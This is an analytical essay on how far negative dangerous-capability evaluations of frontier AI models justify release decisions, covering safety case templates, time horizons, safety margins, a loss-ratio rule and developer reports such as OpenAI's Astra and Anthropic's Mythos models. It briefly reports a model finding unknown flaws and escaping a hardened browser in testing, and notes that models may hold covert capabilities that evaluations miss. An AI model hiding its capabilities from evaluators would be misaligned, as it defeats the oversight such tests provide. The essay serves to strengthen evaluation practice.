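Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability argument for cyberattacks step by step.

1. The developer lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
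2. The developer tests at least the easiest risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the system can't enable even these, it is unlikely to enable anything worse.
3. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises in finding and exploiting flaws. The pass mark comes from how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only an internet search.
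4. Evaluators run the tests, with as much elicitation as the attacker in the risk model could manage. For the most sophisticated attackers, they continue until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns.
5. The developer records the defeaters, which are the ways the argument could fail.

Some of the defeaters are serious. Commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to choose tasks that the system does badly. Scores on separate tasks may not reflect what the system can do when it combines skills. A state could use private data on software flaws to train the model better than the evaluators did. The template also covers only familiar kinds of attack and relies on monitoring after release to catch new ones.

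Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work could assign probabilities. Probabilities would matter because an argument that needs several plausible claims to be true can be much weaker than any one of them. If it needs six independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is only 74%.

### Is the easier task really necessary?

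The template's second step depends on knowing which attacks are easiest for an AI system, and an indirect argument depends on the harmful task requiring the missing skill. Suppose evaluators test a model on an easier task that half of the models unable to break into a network also fail. If 99% of the models that can break in would pass the task, a failure lowers the probability that this model can break in from a prior of 50% to 2%. If one in five of the models that can break in can do so without the missing skill, the same failure lowers the probability only to 29%.

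Such workarounds are often easy to imagine. A model that can't crack a password may find one in a shared folder. Dassanayake and colleagues describe long manipulation campaigns that would take careful planning, but also simple blackmail using information found online, which might take very little.

A tool may also supply a skill the model lacks, as running code did for the Qwen3 models on deep reasoning problems. Goemans and colleagues want automated agents tested separately from people using a chat window, because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent that achieves more than they could by chatting. Evaluators can solve much of this problem by giving the model every tool an attacker would have, even for the easy tasks.

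### Do models find the same tasks hard as people do?

Evaluators usually rank tasks by how hard people find them. METR does this with time horizons, typically set at a 50% success rate, while AISI used 80%. If the order of difficulty were completely different for models, a model's failure at a ten-minute task would be no evidence about whether it could do a ten-hour one.

On average, tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Over most of the range it did rise almost steadily, which supports inferring that a model that fails at short tasks will also fail at long ones. But between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly changed. A model that can barely complete three-minute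 tasks may therefore need only a small improvement to complete half-hour ones, whereas going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder, even though both are tenfold increases.

An average trend can still be a poor guide to how two particular tasks compare. In Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves, but the models mostly failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Anyone who ranked the puzzles by number of moves would have wrongly taken the River Crossing failures as evidence that the longer Tower of Hanoi was also too hard. Similarly, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of one AISI range but could complete a 32-step attack in another.

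Models' abilities also differ by type of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can easily train models on the results. Progress in other work may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises recent tests in which AI models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

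Failing an easier task is the most convincing evidence of inability when that task requires the same kind of work as the dangerous one. For example, failure at basic programming is good evidence that a model can't write a complicated exploit, but poor judgment of philosophical arguments is very weak evidence, even if people who write exploits also tend to judge such arguments well.

Uneven abilities can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of the length of tasks models can complete with figures from work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If these figures are right, a model that passes a ten-hour test may still fail at much shorter, messy real-world tasks. Relying on this difference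 for safety would be unwise, though, because an attacker can often choose a target that resembles the tests.

### When models pass nearly every task

Evaluators can only set an upper limit on a model's ability from the tests it fails, and there are few of these when it passes almost everything. In Bova and colleagues' terms, sensitivity falls to zero above the hardest test, so the model's true level could be anywhere above that point.

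METR's original suite reached this point early in 2026. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR then estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the estimate literally, partly because the suite has few very long tasks and many of their human completion times are guesses. AISI's extrapolated estimate of about 14 hours for cyber tasks has a similar weakness, because it assumes that success would keep falling at the same rate beyond the tasks tested.

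Developers had the same difficulty with their own thresholds. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR employee, describes how Anthropic had used a set of tests to rule out a higher level of danger in earlier models. Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, and Anthropic then relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Outsiders may reasonably give their opinion less weight than a test the model had failed, since the researchers worked for the developer.

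METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Some of the remaining failures are on open-ended work, such as designing evaluations, where people have to judge the result. Those failures restore some of the missing evidence, but they are harder to interpret than a missing forty-character string because they depend on the judges' standards. They are also of little use for estimating capability on dangerous tasks that software can check, such as breaking into a network.

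Longer tests are slow and expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The suite might be out of date before it was finished. The post predicts that if progress continues at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

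### Safety margins

A developer can allow for the gap by strengthening safeguards at a capability level below the one believed to be dangerous. The distance between the two levels is a safety margin. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds so that a better elicitation technique or an attacker's private data does not immediately make the model dangerous.

A margin works only if the tests within it are sensitive. Suppose the dangerous level is 5 and stronger safeguards begin when a model shows level 2. A model that has just reached level 5 would fail to trigger the stronger safeguards 5% of the time if r is 1, and 74% of the time if r is 0.1.

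The size of a margin is also hard to judge. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't measure the distance between them, because a small step in score may correspond to a large step in real ability. A score ten points below the threshold could therefore be a wide margin or almost none. Time horizons have more meaningful units but are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) finds in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human task times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time is much more reliable, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

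Kinniment and colleagues estimate that doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the dangerous level is ten times the length of the longest task current models can do, new models will reach it in about a year. From 2019 to 2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, closing the same gap would have taken almost two years.

Testing errors reduce the same margin. If the estimated horizons are too low by a factor of 2.3, more than four of those twelve months are already gone. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget multiplied the estimated horizon by about seven, and an underestimate of that size would leave less than two months.

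Progress may also speed up after a developer has set its margin. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). A margin based on the earlier pace would last about half as long as planned, or as little as a third at the top of the interval. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

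These calculations treat progress as smooth, but a developer's models improve in jumps. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, so a single release would have exceeded a twofold margin above the older model. The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was much larger on Anthropic's Firefox test. A developer that needs several months to prepare stronger safeguards has to start before a jump like that happens.

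## What a report may claim from negative results

A developer can't wait until it is certain that a model lacks a dangerous capability before deciding whether to release the model. It has to judge how improbable the capability must be to justify release, and that depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### A rule for acting on the odds

Suppose a developer can release a model with its usual safeguards or delay it until stronger ones are ready. If the model lacks the capability, the delay is needless. Call the cost of that mistake 1. If the model has the capability, releasing it is a mistake that costs L times as much. Let P be the probability of the capability after all the tests. The expected cost of releasing is P × L, and the expected cost of delaying is 1 − P. Releasing is therefore the better choice only if:

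P × L ≤ 1 − P, which is the same as P / (1 − P) ≤ 1/L

The left side of the second inequality is the odds that the model has the capability. Kaur derives the same rule and calls L the loss ratio. If missing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the odds must be at most 1 to 100, so P must be about 1% or less.

Suppose a well-equipped team now runs three campaigns against the invented company network, and the model fails all three. Before testing, the team thought there was a 30% chance that the model could break in. It puts q, the chance that a working campaign would find the capability, at 0.6. It also sees a 15% chance (b) that all its campaigns share a flaw that would hide the capability. It verifies every apparent success, so f is zero. The formula for campaigns with a common flaw then gives:

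likelihood ratio = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.4³ ≈ 0.204

odds = (0.3 / 0.7) × 0.204 ≈ 0.088

These odds correspond to a probability of about 8%. Further campaigns of the same kind can't bring it below 6%, because the shared flaw would make them fail too. Both figures are far above the 1% the team needs when L is 100.

The next table varies one input at a time. The last column gives the largest L at which releasing the model after three failed campaigns would still be the better choice.

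| Input changed | Probability after three failures | Lowest it can go with more of the same | Largest L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 6% | 11 |
| Prior of 10% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 44 |
| Prior of 50% | 17% | 13% | 4.9 |
| b = 0.05 | 4.5% | 2.1% | 21 |
| b = 0.3 | 13% | 11% | 6.8 |
| q = 0.3 | 16% | 6% | 5.3 |
| q = 0.9 | 6% | 6% | 15 |

Most of these inputs are judgements. The team can check that f is close to zero and estimate q with positive controls. The prior and b are much harder to estimate, and reasonable people could disagree about both by a factor of three. L is a value judgement. A delay hurts the developer, while the public would bear most of the harm from a missed capability, so a developer that sets L itself may set it too low.

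No single change in the table lowers the probability to 1%, but using different methods can. If the team ran three campaigns with each of two methods whose flaws were independent, six failures would lower the probability to 1.8%. Nine failures with three such methods would lower it to 0.4%. A 5% chance of a flaw common to all three methods would raise that to 2.4%.

The developer could also release the model with the safeguards it would need if it had the capability. A false alarm would then result only in unnecessary safeguards. If these are a tenth as burdensome as a delay, L rises from 100 to 1,000, and the developer should leave the safeguards out only if the probability that the model has the capability is below about 0.1%. Developers therefore need stronger negative results to justify skipping less burdensome precautions.

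### Who has to show what

Developers have begun to take precautions before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not "rule out" this level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI isolated its test environments, extended its monitoring and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements.

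Further tests settled the question within four weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a public test of exploit development. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. With experts leading the work, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI then declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, the stricter controls would have started more than three weeks later.

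Anthropic assigns the burden of proof differently for different threats. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. In its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, but still applied the expanded biological safeguards it had chosen for an earlier model, so an error in that conclusion would matter less.

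Anthropic has also moved away from treating thresholds as yes-or-no tests. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on overall risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, revises the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons, so two verdicts of "below the threshold" from different months may refer to different thresholds. The report also lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

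Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes practice across the industry body's members. They use three main arguments that a model is not too dangerous:

- The new model is no more capable than one that developers have already judged safe.
- It lacks a skill that experts consider a bottleneck for the attack.
- It does not help people succeed in a realistic simulation of the attack.

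Comparing a new model with an older one takes the least work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over. Anthropic made such a comparison in July, when it described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk.

The Forum recommends matching elicitation to what likely attackers could achieve, and testing a version of the model that rarely refuses. Because elicitation techniques improve after a release, it suggests leaving a buffer or treating a result as valid only for a limited time, and setting a date for retesting. It adds that developers may test more models than necessary, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test. This implies that L is greater than 1, but the Forum doesn't give a number.

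The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act, has similar requirements. Signatories should elicit capabilities well enough that they are unlikely to underestimate a model, and at least as well as likely misusers could. They should also leave a safety margin for poor elicitation and for improvements after the test, and explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Because companies define their own risk levels, two signatories could draw different conclusions from the same negative result.

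### Conclusions beside their evidence

Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" is based mainly on the judgement of a few experts. They worked with the model on attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Reviewers found errors of a factor of ten or more and doses that turned out to be guesses. The model also tended to settle on the same design however they prompted it.

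These weaknesses support the verdict, and the experts found them in a version without the usual safety training, although it still refused occasionally. In a harmless exercise, however, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had only general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. Since CB-2 is about replacing specialists, this result makes the verdict less secure, though five teams are too few to show much.

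In a similar exercise, teams using Mythos 5.2 produced plans that graders thought would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict. Without an answer, readers can't tell whether 3 out of 10 is close to the threshold. The teams also had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model. An attacker might fix such problems, so the low scores may understate what the model can contribute.

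Anthropic's conclusion about automated research has a different weakness. In September, it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold for automated research because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and because the model was not close to replacing its researchers. In November, METR estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic go about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. Mowshowitz therefore objects to Anthropic's decision not to apply the threshold to Mythos 5.2. An estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 can't show that the true figure is below 2. The pace of progress therefore no longer gives Anthropic's conclusion much support, though the conclusion could still be right if the model remains far from replacing researchers.

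METR's own wording is more cautious, and it lets readers see what evidence it had. In its summary of tests on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) writes that it is "uncertain", but thinks it unlikely that the model can fully automate AI research and development. It dates its observations to 23 September, says that it had interface access and some information from Anthropic, and refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal evidence. It also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with a staff member. It ran only a few tests of its own, over 10 business days, which is half the time that the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

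Many reports from 2025 gave readers much less information. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI noted that the fourth was becoming too easy. It still judged its models to be only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, and did not say what result would have shown that they already could. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently help with the key stages of making such weapons, and published its scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 below its threshold for biological weapons without making clear which tests it had based that decision on.

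The elicitation behind some of these reports also looked weak. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic recorded 0.24 for one Claude model and 0.21 for its predecessor, but METR had already obtained 0.51 from the predecessor. Anthropic wrote in its report that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. That may be true, but Anthropic did not explain the difference, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gap came from elicitation. Google DeepMind's score on a similar test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

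A verdict given without an explanation may still be right, since the developer may have good evidence that it hasn't published, but outsiders have to take it on trust. The 2026 reports are better in this respect, because they name specific weaknesses and more often treat an uncertain capability as present. They still rarely state in advance what result would change the conclusion.

### Evaluations as experiments

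In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends reading evaluations the way scientists read one another's papers, by asking what the researchers actually measured and what claims that supports. For example, a sound measurement may show that treated cells contain less of a protein than untreated ones, but it can't show whether the treatment reduced production of the protein or sped up its breakdown.

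In one of Batalis's AI examples, a model spots errors that testers have added to published laboratory protocols. Success at this is not direct evidence that the model could help someone work out why a real experiment had failed. Failure is also weak evidence that it couldn't, because a model that misses the planted errors might still give useful advice to someone who can describe what went wrong in the lab. To draw either conclusion, evaluators need evidence that the two abilities are correlated.

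Batalis does not intend this as criticism of evaluations. A well-run experiment can be valid without supporting a broader claim, and knowing the limits of the evidence helps researchers choose the next experiment.

### What readers need to know

To weigh a negative result, readers need at least six pieces of information:

- The number of independent attempts at each task, the number of successes, and the highest success rate still compatible with them.
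- The budget for each attempt, how much of it the model used, and how success or partial progress grew as it used more.
- The evaluators' access, including the version of the model, its tools and scaffold, whether it refused, whether they could train it, and how long they had.
- How often the same method found the capability in models known to have it.
- The threshold, and what result would have changed the conclusion, both fixed before the test.
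- The date of the test and the date or event that will trigger a retest.

Kaur proposes a longer template that also includes the false-positive rate, the correlation between similar attempts and the likelihood ratio. Developers already have most of this information when they finish a test. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one rate of harmful output reported with both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact total. None of the documents gave the information about correlation that readers would need to interpret such a rate. Kaur also wants independent reviewers to judge whether a test's design supports the claim the developer draws from it.

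The date of a negative result matters because both models and reports change. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and corrected its scores on a health benchmark 19 days later, after finding a misconfiguration. In another dated correction, about alignment tests, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to capability tests.

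The wording of a conclusion should match the evidence behind it. The table applies this to the invented network test.

| Claim | What the evaluators need |
|---|---|
| The model failed all ten attempts | An accurate log |
| It succeeds in less than 26% of attempts under these conditions (95% confidence) | Ten independent attempts |
| A method that usually finds this capability did not find it | Positive controls that resemble the new model |
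| The model probably lacks the capability | A prior, q and b, with reasons for each |
| The capability is improbable enough to release the model without stronger safeguards | Odds of at most 1/L, with L stated |

The original ten attempts support only the first two claims. An accurate summary would be: "The model failed ten attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each, with one prompt and one scaffold. We did not test the method on a model known to have the capability, and a larger budget or a better scaffold might change the result." This is longer than "the model could not compromise a small company network", but someone who reads only the summary will know how limited the test was.

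### If no test is good enough, why test?

A developer could reasonably object that this standard makes testing pointless. In the worked example, no number of similar failures to elicit the capability would satisfy a loss ratio of 100, so the developer would have to delay the model or add safeguards even if every test came back negative.

One reason is that the tests might elicit the capability. Before the three campaigns, the team had a 24% chance of discovering that the model could break in. A developer learns from such a discovery which safeguards it needs, as OpenAI did from Astra's results.

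Negative results can also change a decision when the stakes are lower. With a loss ratio of 10, the developer should not release the model on the 30% prior alone, but it should after the three failures. A single careless campaign with a q of 0.1 would lower the probability only to 28%, which is still too high to justify release. Graded claims therefore reward careful testing, while reporting only "no evidence of the capability" gives careless and careful tests the same credit.

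How much a test can establish also depends on how rare the harmful behaviour is. In Kaur's calculations, 520 prompts with no harmful output multiply the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by about 14. The same result raises the odds of a rate of 1 in 20,000 over 1 in 10,000 by less than 3%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. For the rarest harms, though, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks, state that negative results can't certify safety at any feasible scale, and name the other evidence they rely on.
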